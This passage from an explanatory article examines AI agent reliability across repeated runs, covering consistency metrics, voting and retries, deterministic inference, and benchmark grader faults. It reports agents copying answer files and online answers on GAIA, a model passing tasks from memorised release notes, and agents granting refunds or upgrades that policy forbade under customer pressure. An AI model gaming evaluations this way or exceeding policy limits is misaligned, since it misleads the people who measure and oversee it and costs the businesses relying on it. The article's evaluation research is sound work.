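Scores from before and after the correction are not comparable, and a corrected score is no longer a share of tasks. The corrected score also depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 over sets of five runs, because the runs in some sets would agree by luck, but its score would approach 0 with more runs.

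The researchers compare the routes of successful runs in two ways. One score measures whether the agent takes the same types of action equally often, and the other whether it takes them in the same order. Suppose the refund agent reads the policy, finds the order and pays the refund in one run, but finds the order before reading the policy in another. Both runs contain the same actions, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means replacing two of the three steps, so the order score is only 0.33. Agents generally scored higher on the types of action than on their order. On the airline tasks, Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page lists 0.88 for types and 0.82 for order.

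The resource score depends on how much costs, running times and similar quantities vary relative to their averages. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on the airline tasks, which corresponds to a typical standard deviation of about 17% of the average. A company could budget for that much variation. Resource use varied more on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. According to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, accuracy on GAIA rose from 52.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.2% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but overall consistency rose only from 0.72 to 0.76. On the airline tasks, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 82.1% and consistency from 0.74 to 0.81. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because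 a larger model can find more ways to approach the same task.

The researchers also describe outcome consistency as low for all models, which is harder to reconcile with the corrected scores. In late November 2026, the dashboard's averages over both benchmarks ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, and the four most accurate agents scored highest, between 0.81 and 0.87. For those four, two runs of the same task disagreed about 8% to 12% of the time. That is still too often for unsupervised refunds, but the lowest-scoring agent's runs disagreed about 28% of the time.

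Some of that improvement follows from accuracy itself. An agent that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails has little room to vary, although Rabanser and colleagues present their measures as independent of accuracy. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeded 16.7% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.80, while the agent with the lowest consistency had an accuracy of 50.3%. Readers therefore need an accuracy score to interpret a consistency score.

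With only 26 airline tasks, one task's results can move the outcome score by almost 0.04, so small differences between models on that benchmark mean little. The dashboard covers models only up to mid-2026 and does not include OpenAI's GPT-6 series.

### When the ranking stays the same

Results on individual tasks can vary a lot without changing which agent scores best. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) gave agents 32 scientific programs to speed up. The reward for each task is the share of the original running time that the agent saves, so a correct program that runs twice as fast earns 50%. A program that gives wrong results earns nothing.

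Eight agents attempted all 32 tasks in each of three rounds. An agent's reward on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 percentage points on average, but its average reward over all the tasks had a standard deviation of only 0.6 to 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last in every round. Only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents changed order between any two rounds.

A single round would have been enough for a company to choose the best of these agents, but a scientist with one program to speed up would still have had reason to try the same agent twice.

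The ranking was stable partly because the agents' average scores over the three rounds were widely spread, from 12% to 36%. The pairs that changed places had similar scores. Liu and colleagues also tested 16 agents on a revised version of the benchmark, scoring one run per task. The two Claude models led, but below them, no agent was clearly better than the next one down once the researchers allowed for the choice of tasks. They warn that one run per task is not enough to rank agents whose scores differ by only a few points.

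Some of the variation came from the grader. Liu and colleagues ran the same grading software two more times on each of 173 finished programs by two agents. For ten programs, the two new grades for correctness differed. Seven of these had numerical errors that were within the permitted limit one time and outside it the other, and three failed to run one of the two times. The researchers estimate that differences between repeated gradings account for about a third of the variance between GPT-6 Astra's runs, though with only three runs this estimate is very imprecise.

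### A grader that is right

Grading the same work twice can reveal an inconsistent grader, but not one that makes the same mistake every time. If the answer key for an airline task wrongly requires a refund, an agent that correctly refuses the refund in all five runs will fail all five. Its pass^5 on that task will be 0 and its outcome consistency will be 1, and more runs will make the wrong score look more certain without correcting it.

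This happened with *τ-bench*, where Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Princeton lists GPT-5.2's accuracy as 51.6% on all 50 tasks and 67.7% on the 26 sound ones. The faulty tasks may also have been harder, so the errors may not explain the whole gap. But they would have misled anyone who used the benchmark to decide which requests to leave to staff, because a task with a wrong answer key looks the same as one the agent can't do.

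A grader can also pass work that should fail. When the Princeton researchers audited their GAIA harness, they found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and that some had gone straight to copies of the answers online. An agent that copies an answer gets it right every time, so it scores very well on both accuracy and consistency. The transcript would show the copying, but a program that checks only the final answer would miss it. The researchers have since removed the answers from the file and blocked the common websites that host them.

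## Should the variation be reduced or accepted?

Consistency matters where variation does harm, but it has no value by itself, since an agent that refuses every refund or copies every answer can be perfectly consistent. Reducing variation can also make an agent slower, more expensive and sometimes less accurate.

### The case for reducing it

Engineers of safety-critical systems treat variation as a fault in its own right, because an operator cannot predict from a good average what the system will do next time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that US aviation rules require flight-critical software to run deterministically, and that a reactor's protection system must respond identically every time conditions require a shutdown.

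The comparison applies only partly to agents. A reactor's protection system responds to a limited set of measurements, and engineers can specify the right response in advance. An agent receives requests in ordinary language, and somebody has to decide when two requests count as the same case.

When two cases are clearly the same, as in the airline example, the company can't point to any fact about the request that justifies different results. Rabanser and colleagues add that varying routes make an agent harder to audit. An auditor who has read ten transcripts of one route has learned little about another.

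New York City's chatbot for business owners, released in the autumn of 2023, is a well-known example of unreliable answers. It answered questions but took no actions, and some of its answers would have led businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

In The Markup's original report, republished by HackerNoon as *Businesses are being told to break the law*, one reporter asked the chatbot whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers and got the correct answer, yes. Ten other staff members asked the same question and all got the same wrong answer. Quartz later asked the chatbot a similar question and got the correct answer, although the city may have changed the chatbot by then. The February 2026 preprint by Rabanser and colleagues differs from The Markup's report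 in stating that the chatbot gave ten journalists different incorrect answers to the same question.

The answers did vary, so the advice a landlord received depended partly on luck. But the ten wrong answers agreed, and a landlord who asked ten times to be safe would only have become more confident in a mistake. Making the chatbot more consistent might only have removed its occasional correct answers. The city had taken the chatbot down by February 4, 2026, after Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable".

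### The case for accepting it

Many tasks have several good answers. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan remark in *New Paper*, a summary of the Princeton research, that a creative writing assistant would be terrible at its job if it produced the same story every time. The same is true of an agent that suggests product names or ways to organize a report. Requiring an agent to follow one set of steps can also penalize a valid method, so Anthropic advises teams to grade the result rather than the steps.

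Variation also makes retrying worthwhile, since an agent that repeated itself exactly would gain nothing from further runs. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the coding tasks in an average single run, but 76.2% at least once in five runs.

Some models also do better in a single run when the temperature is above 0. DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0, and this 11-point gap grew to 15 points in the harness its developers had used to train it. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration improves this model's problem-solving. Devstral-2 showed no significant difference.

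The Devstral-2 comparison is the less demanding of the two, because the model's recommended temperature is only 0.2 and moving it to 0 is a much smaller change. The DeepSWE-preview result may also have occurred because temperature 0 harms a model whose developers tuned it for a higher setting. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that temperatures below 1.0 may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. An agent stuck in a loop would fail even if exploration were not useful.

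Temperature seems to matter less for short answers. ICLR Blogposts describes a 100-question multiple-choice exam on which GPT-3.5's accuracy stayed level at temperatures between 0 and 1 and fell towards zero near 1.6. GPT-3.5 is an old model and the task is simple, so a team that wants to lower an agent's temperature still needs to measure its success rate at both the current and the lower setting.

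### Voting over several answers

A harness can run the agent several times and return the most common answer. In Mehta's tests, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy only slightly, from 81.5% for single runs to 82.2% for the majority of three. If the agent had an 81.5% chance of being right on every question, the majority of three independent runs would be right 91% of the time.

Voting added at most 2 percentage points for any of the four models, compared with 5 to 17 points in earlier research on models that reasoned through a question without tools. The gain was small because the errors were concentrated on particular questions. If the agent gets a question wrong in most of its runs, the wrong answer usually wins the vote. Mehta suggests that an early wrong action commits an agent to a bad route.

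Agreement was more useful for deciding which answers to trust. When all three runs agreed, the answers from Claude, GPT-5 and Llama were right 87–88% of the time, 6 to 14 points better than a single run. The runs agreed on only 54–62% of the questions, so someone would have had to handle the rest. Gemini 3 Pro improved by only about one point.

This filter cannot catch an error that the agent repeats. Mehta classed a question as consistently wrong if the agent followed at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs and the majority answer was wrong. Such questions accounted for 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's. Some were grading errors, such as marking "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul".

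Voting also requires answers that can match, and two correct code fixes or two good reports will rarely have the same text. If the agent takes actions, each run needs a separate copy of the database. Otherwise, the shop would pay a refund on every run.

### Choosing the best of several

The harness can use a grader instead of a vote, either keeping the attempt that scores highest or stopping at the first one that passes. This can select a correct answer that appears only once, but it depends entirely on the grader's accuracy.

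Suppose a coding agent writes a correct fix in 30% of its attempts, and the tests pass all of these. In another 10% of attempts, the fix is wrong but passes anyway, because the tests do not cover the fault. The harness keeps trying until a fix passes or it runs out of attempts:

| Attempts allowed | Accepts a correct fix | Accepts a wrong fix | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
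| 2 | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| 5 | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| 20 | 75% | 25% | 0% |

If p is the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and f is the chance that it is wrong and passes, then the share of accepted fixes that are correct is p / (p + f), which is 75% here. Running more attempts makes it more likely that at least one will pass, but it doesn't change this share.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on two sets of short programming exercises. It used each set's original tests to accept programs and a much larger set of tests to check which of those were correct. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the original tests. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

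The best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing were free. Exercises still unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, and a program that eventually passes on a hard exercise is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program does more damage than a correct one is worth, the best number of attempts can be zero. The study's models are old, so its error rates are out of date, but the limit on accuracy follows from arithmetic and applies to newer models too.

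Mathematical proofs in a formal language are the main exception. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so f is 0 and a team can keep trying for as long as its budget allows. A model used as the grader may also accept invalid ones. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a model scored up to 256 solutions to each competition problem and picked the best. Manual checking gave lower accuracy than automatic checking, and the gap persisted however many solutions the model chose from.

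### How far Brooker's objection holds

Brooker's objection to pass@k also rests on how people use agents. People who try an agent ten times and see it work once conclude that it is "a piece of junk". People also give agents jobs with many steps and are satisfied only when every step works. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 60% of the time.

The dice analogy makes the problem look worse than it usually is, because every roll has the same chance of success. Retries do not help with a task that the agent always fails, which is why Devstral-2's pass@5 was only 76.2%.

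However, somebody still has to find the successful run, which is the more important part of the objection. Bjarnason and colleagues identified successes with the benchmark's own tests, but a developer with a newly reported fault has no such tests. The 76.2% is therefore the most the developer could gain from five attempts, and weaker tests would lower it. Pass@k is a fair measure of an agent only if the user will have a grader about as good as the benchmark's and can discard failed attempts without harm. A company fixing well-tested code may meet both conditions, but a shop paying refunds meets neither.

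### Lower temperature

Lowering the temperature reduces only the randomness of sampling, and many customers no longer have this option. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error if a program sets a temperature other than the default. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove the setting from their programs.

Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* suggests controlling the output with the model's thinking level or with a schema, which is a fixed format for the answer. A schema can ensure that a refund request has an amount field containing a number, but not that the number is right.

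### Batch-invariant computation

Arithmetic that does not depend on the batch removes the rounding differences but makes the chips less efficient. In the original tests by Thinking Machines, which ICLR Blogposts summarizes, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) measured an average slowdown of 34% with the two faster versions of its attention software. The developers recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

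Making one request deterministic can slow down others that do not need it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests at once on SGLang and generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use slower arithmetic, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text at full speed and then rechecks only the requests that need to be repeatable.

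Newer deterministic methods slow the model down much less. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) keeps the shape of the batch fixed, so the ordinary routines always add a given request's numbers in the same order. One version took 0.5–0.8% longer than ordinary batching in the same software and ran more than twice as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The guarantee holds only while the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. *EigenAI* (2026) reports about 1.8% of added delay for a different deterministic system. These percentages come from different machines and workloads, so they cannot be used to rank the methods, but they show that determinism need not halve the speed.

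The benefit of reducing the variation depends on how often batching changes an action. Qi and colleagues found that changing the batch altered the tool call for 2 of 188 requests, or about 1%. If every call in a run of 50 carried the same risk, about 40% of runs would contain at least one altered call.

According to LMSYS, SGLang's deterministic mode also works at temperatures above 0 with a fixed seed. A team could therefore run DeepSWE-preview at a temperature of 1.0, where it works best, and still reproduce a failed run exactly, as long as the team also recorded the tool outputs.

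### Fixed workflows and tighter instructions

In a fixed workflow, program code decides the order of the steps, and the model does only the work within each step. This makes the order easy to audit but may leave the more troublesome variation in place. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* compared repeated runs of 19 tasks by six models, on a scale where 1 means identical. The sequence of tools scored 0.87 on average, and the arguments passed to them scored 0.69. A workflow would fix the sequence, which was already fairly stable, but arguments such as the refund amount could still vary.

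A workflow also cannot use a better route that its designers did not foresee. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an agent tries different strategies during development and follows one settled plan after release. They present this as speculative and have not tested it.

Clearer instructions remove variation that comes from ambiguity. In an example from Anthropic, an agent is told to write a script but not where to save it, and the tests check only one location. The agent may then fail even if its script is correct.

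Instructions can also change how a model approaches a decision. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) had models separate facts, assumptions and value judgements before deciding. This reduced instability somewhat, though the effect depended on the model. The study used students' everyday decisions, written in Korean, and does not claim that the answers improved. A model can consistently follow a clear instruction and still do the wrong thing if the instruction is mistaken or does not cover the case. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 4.7 reads instructions more literally than its predecessor and doesn't apply a rule given for one item to another unless told to, so precise wording matters more with such a model.

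### Checks on the final state

A program can check only the agent's result and let the agent choose how to reach it. Before the shop pays a refund, for example, the program can confirm that the order exists, that the amount does not exceed the price paid, and that the money is going to the original card.

Such a check stops some bad results without making the agent more consistent. It also misses unequal treatment within the permitted range. If the agent refunds $54.04 to one customer and $40 to another in the same position, both amounts are below the limit. The program would have to calculate the correct amount itself to find the error.

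### Repeating an answer exactly

Suppose the refund agent handles a particular message correctly in 70% of its runs. If the shop fixes the seed and makes the computation deterministic, every run on that message will give the same result, which has a 70% chance of being right. The average success rate over many different messages stays the same, but each error now repeats until somebody corrects it. This also makes errors easier to reproduce and fix.

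Exact repetition also requires identical input. A customer who writes "please end my plan" may want the same thing as one who writes "I want to cancel my subscription", but the tokens differ, so the model calculates different probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with technical faults such as server crashes, but that rewording the instructions reduced performance substantially. ICLR Blogposts reports that even changes to spacing, capital letters or brackets have caused large swings in accuracy.

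Customers rarely send identical messages, so a shop that wants to treat them equally gains little from getting the same decision when a message is repeated exactly. It needs to test several wordings of the same request, with the facts unchanged, and check whether the decision changes.

### Choosing for a particular task

Whether to reduce the variation depends on whether the team can undo a bad result, how much harm a bad run does, whether a reliable check exists, and whether the team must treat similar cases the same way.

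The team should consider equal treatment first, because a choice among answers that are each acceptable can still be unfair. Where equal treatment matters, ordinary program code should apply the rule, and the agent should only gather the facts. If a result is expensive and hard to undo, the team should check it before it takes effect and judge the agent by pass^k. If failed attempts cost little and a reliable check exists, the team should keep the variation and retry when an attempt fails. If no such check exists but a person will read the result and can easily reject it, variation is usually acceptable.

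The cost of a bad run also sets a minimum success rate. If a good run is worth B and a bad run costs C, running the agent without a check pays off only when its success rate is above C / (B + C). Suppose a correct refund saves the shop $5 of staff time and a wrong one costs it $54. The agent has to be right more than 91.5% of the time. At 90%, the shop loses an average of 90 cents per request. If a program catches half of the wrong refunds, the shop gains an average of $1.80 per request, before counting the time staff spend on the refunds it blocks.

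| | Refund decision | Code fix | Draft report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the team undo it? | Not easily, once the money has moved | Yes, before release | Yes, until someone acts on it |
| Cost of a bad run | The refund, and perhaps a complaint | Low if caught, possibly high after release | The reader's time, or a bad decision |
| Reliable check | For the order, amount and card | Tests, if they cover the fault | For figures and quotations only |
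| Must like cases match? | Yes | No | Usually not |

For the refund, code should decide whether the customer qualifies and calculate the amount from the order. The agent can interpret the message, find the order and explain the decision, and the wording can vary. A request that arrives two days late needs either a written rule about goodwill or one staff member who decides all such cases. Running the agent five times and keeping the most generous answer would undermine the refund policy.

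For the code fix, the team can run several attempts in separate copies of the project and keep those that pass the tests. It should allow only a few attempts and have a developer read the chosen fix before release. A fault in payment software needs more tests and fewer attempts than a misplaced button, because a wrong fix that passes the tests would do more damage.

The team can let the structure and wording of the draft report vary, and might ask for two or three drafts. If the drafts give different figures for the same quantity, at least one is wrong and somebody should check the source. If the drafts agree, the figure may still be wrong, as the ten journalists in New York discovered. If a report recommends which job applicants to interview, the team should reduce the variation, as with the refund, because applicants with the same qualifications should get the same recommendation.

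## What can a person judge that an automatic test cannot?

An automatic test compares an agent's result with something written in advance. The person who sets a task puts part of what they want into a written request. Somebody, often a different person, then turns part of that request into a test. Some of what the first person wanted can be lost at each step.

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to show prices with two decimal places, and the test checks that 12.5 appears as "12.50". In one run, the agent cuts off extra digits instead of rounding, so 19.999 appears as 19.99 rather than 20.00. The test passes this bad work because it includes no such price. In another run, the agent rounds correctly but names its function `show_price`, while the test calls `format_price`, so the test fails good work. The shop also sells in Japan, where prices have no decimals, but neither the request nor the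 test covers this, so every run could pass and still show Japanese prices incorrectly.

A developer can find the rounding error by reading the code, and tell from the error message that only the function's name is wrong. The yen problem is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to know something about the shop that nobody wrote down.

### Passing the tests and failing the review

Most coding benchmarks count a task as solved when the tests pass. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, which examined whether maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, would agree. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The study covered 95 of the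 benchmark's 500 tasks and five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch (add it to the project) or ask for changes first. METR told them that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They may sometimes have guessed which, because their projects had already merged the human patches and AI-written code often has a recognizable style.

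On average, the agents' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than the share of tasks on which the maintainers would have merged the patch. METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. This seems fair, since in a small check of 27 tasks, the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one.

Some of the gap could come from maintainers who are strict or inconsistent with everyone. To estimate this, METR had them review 47 of the human patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests. After this correction, the gap is 24.2 points.

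Together, the two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers would have merged the agents' work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

In making this adjustment, METR assumes that maintainers reject good agent patches as often as they rejected the human ones. It also treats the 68% as exact, although it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 29 points. The size of the gap is uncertain, but there is little doubt that it exists. METR tried a looser standard too, counting a patch as good if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, and the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores.

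The maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests mainly because they did not solve the reported problem, broke other code, or were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing patches that did not do what was required. Complaints about later Claude models shifted towards code quality, which was substantially worse in GPT-5's patches than in those from Anthropic's models.

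Better tests could catch many patches that don't work. Poor quality is harder to test for, because badly organized code can work correctly now and cause trouble only when somebody has to change it.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer as a reviewer, so the study can't show whether pytest has higher standards or had a stricter reviewer.

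METR does not conclude that agents cannot write mergeable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers worked without their projects' usual automatic checks, which made the reviews less realistic, but METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

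The models are now old, and METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter studies, includes no repeat with newer ones as of November 16, 2026. The closest later evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark that Cognition, a coding-agent company, released in June 2026. Maintainers wrote down what they would require before merging a patch, so that programs and model judges could check for it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

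Those scores are weighted averages over many criteria, not merge rates, and a patch that misses an essential requirement gets zero. The tasks also differ from METR's. The results suggest that newer models still often fall short of maintainers' standards, but they do not show whether the gap METR measured has narrowed.

Newer work also shows that patches can pass their tests and still contain unneeded edits. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) identified 2,717 such edits in 6,724 passing patches. The researchers simulated removing edits one at a time, restoring any edit whose removal made the agent's own tests fail. This eliminated 70% of the unneeded edits, but more than 40% of the edits it removed were necessary. Another 617 unneeded edits stayed because the agent had written tests for them, which failed when the edits were removed.

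A maintainer's approval does not prove that a patch is good, either. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), 4.5% of merged agent-written changes needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human changes. Information available at merge time, such as the amount of review activity, barely helped predict which changes would later need fixing. The study recommends that reviewers read the code itself and that teams keep monitoring it after the merge.

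### Failing a test with good work

Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the answer key listed "96.124991…". Some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved chance, so nobody could reproduce their results exactly. After Anthropic fixed the faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%.

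The harness also changed, so the change of grader does not explain the whole 53-point rise. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) attribute a 17% underestimate on this benchmark to overly strict numerical limits. A person who knows what the number is for can see that 96.12 is close enough. The same rounding might be unacceptable in a bank's accounts, so a test's limit should suit the task.

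Opus 4.5 also failed its test in the flight-booking example described earlier, where it upgraded a customer's cabin so that it could change the flight. Anthropic's guide to testing agents calls this a better solution for the user. A reviewer could see from the transcript that the agent had found a solution the test's designers had not considered, but would have to ask the airline whether to allow it.

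A faulty test can even penalize an agent for following instructions. Anthropic reports that some of METR's tasks told agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction failed and did worse than models that ignored it. When METR (2026) revised its set of 170 tasks, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 others. Most of the changes dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or tasks that an agent could easily exploit.

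OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details in the code that the task description did not ask for. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

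In one task, the agent must make a diagram tool recognize type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a program expects. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another task, the description covers only one of the three reported problems that the developer's original fix addressed, but the tests check all three.

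A task like this can also reward a model for remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` option that the description did not explicitly request. The model's reasoning showed that it knew about the option from Django's release notes. An equally capable model that had not seen those notes would probably have failed.

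OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. It withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too, as it explains in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 | 286 |
| Reason for choosing them | o3 did not solve them consistently | An automatic filter flagged them |
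| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 by AI agents and a researcher; 249 by engineers |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16% | 27% or 34% |

The 59.4% in the earlier audit applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, so the share of the whole benchmark is much lower. The true shares could be higher than those in the table, because neither audit included a close review of the remaining tasks.

Engineers and AI agents reviewing SWE-Bench Pro differed most over tests that checked too little. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. People may be better at noticing what a test leaves out, although the engineers may also have been too ready to call a task broken. Human review does not guarantee sound tasks, even when three experts approve every task, as they did for SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024.

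### Finding a faulty grader in the transcripts

Repeated runs can show which tasks to examine more closely. Anthropic advises that a task a leading model fails in every one of many runs is more likely to be broken than beyond the model's ability. Kirgis and colleagues similarly searched the airline tasks in *τ-bench* for those that agents passed less than 5% of the time and those on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. They used the patterns they found to write criteria for model judges, which compared the transcripts with the answer key. Then they checked each task by hand.

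They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, close to the 24 that Rabanser and colleagues had excluded. Nine had answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. Their average on the faulty tasks was therefore about 1.6%, so half of the benchmark had given almost no information about the agents.

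The transcripts also showed differences that were not visible in the scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but when customers kept pushing, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to grant a refund, credit or upgrade that the policy forbade. A company choosing between them would want to know this, because real customers may push harder than the simulated ones.

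A faulty harness can also make a model look better than it is. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Marius Buleandra of Anthropic compared two models on data-analysis tasks. The newer one scored nine points higher. Buleandra was about to share the result with the company's researchers but read the transcripts first. The newer model tended to limit the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the harness. When Buleandra fixed the harness, much of the gain disappeared.

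More runs would not have exposed the mistake, because the model behaved this way throughout the test. Arize sells software for inspecting transcripts, so it has a commercial interest in showing that inspection is useful, but other researchers have had similar experiences. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the prompt of an agent supplied with *τ-bench* included some of the benchmark's own tasks as worked examples. The researchers discovered this only after they had finished testing the agent, when they used a language model to search the transcripts.

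### When the request leaves out what matters

A manager asks an agent how many customers the shop lost last quarter. In one run, the agent counts closed accounts and answers 212. In another, it counts customers who have not ordered for 90 days and answers 340. Both counts are correct, but they use different definitions of "lost" because the manager never specified one. With only one run, the manager would have seen one plausible number and probably used it.

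Comparing runs can therefore reveal a choice that the request left open. A reviewer still has to separate such choices from errors and from differences that do not matter. A reviewer who knows what the manager wants can decide which meaning is right. Otherwise, the reviewer should ask the manager, since choosing a meaning for the manager would repeat the agent's mistake.

The two results also make it easy to ask precisely whether the user means closed accounts or 90 days without an order. Agents often fail to ask such precise questions. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents handle ambiguous instructions, found that agents given only one turn most often assumed a meaning without saying so. For example, an agent told to "clean up" some data might delete every row with a missing value. Other agents noticed that something was missing from the instruction but only asked the user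 for more details.

Repeated runs, however many, reveal a choice between two meanings only if the agent doesn't always pick the same one. If it picks one meaning in 10% of runs and the other in the rest, five runs have a 41% chance of showing both (1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵), and ten runs have a 65% chance.

Runs often agree even when the request is unclear, at least in small programming exercises. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave language models exercises with incomplete descriptions and compared the programs they wrote. With ten attempts per exercise, all the programs behaved the same way on 50.3% to 73.0% of the exercises, depending on the model and the version of the benchmark. With 25 attempts, the range was 23.8% to 61.6%. Disagreement between runs is a reason to check the request, but checking only when runs disagree can miss unclear requests.

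The closest study of agents on longer tasks, *LHAW* (2026), created 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three benchmarks and ran agents on them. It used the results to sort the versions by whether the missing information was critical to the outcome, made results vary between runs or did no harm. This supports the idea that repeated runs can show which gaps matter. However, the researchers had made the gaps themselves, so they knew where to look. Neither study tested whether people who compare several runs write better requests or get better results, so the case for comparing runs of real requests still rests on argument.

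A team can also have the agent ask questions before it starts. *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (2026) describes two versions of this approach. A system called ClarifyGPT detects ambiguous requirements and asks questions before it writes the final code, which improved the code in its developers' tests. Fakhoury and colleagues proposed using tests to distinguish the possible meanings of a requirement. In the pricing example, the agent could ask whether 500 yen should appear as "500" or "500.00". The shop's owner can answer without reading any code, and the team can turn the answer into a test.

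How much an agent benefits from asking a clarifying question depends on what the request leaves out. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification raises agents' success rate by 15.3 percentage points when the goal is unclear and by 8.1 points when background information is missing or ambiguous. When the request omits a constraint (a rule the work must respect), clarification improves compliance by only 4.5 points. Even after the agent has asked its questions, a reviewer needs to check whether it broke any rules.

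The estimated share of runs in which an agent asked for clarification also varied more across harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 points) than across models (3.9 points). If an agent rarely asks questions, changing the harness may therefore help more than switching models.

Questions take up people's time, so an agent that asks about everything is not much help. HiL-Bench, a benchmark mentioned in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), penalizes agents both for asking too much and for not asking when they should. The harm from not asking depends on the job. According to *ICAE-Bench* (2026), a missing requirement usually affects only part of the code when an agent repairs an existing project, but it can affect the whole design when the agent builds a new one.

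### How much judgement can go into a test

Once a reviewer has noticed a problem, somebody can often write a test for it. After the shop's owner explains about the yen, a developer can add a Japanese price to the tests, and reviewers no longer need to remember the issue. Many of the failures described here therefore arguably call for better tests rather than more reviewers.

For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues had more than 20 maintainers spend over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers separated the requirements that would block a merge from those that affected only the score. They also tried to fool their own graders by writing a bad solution that might pass and a good but unusual one that might fail.

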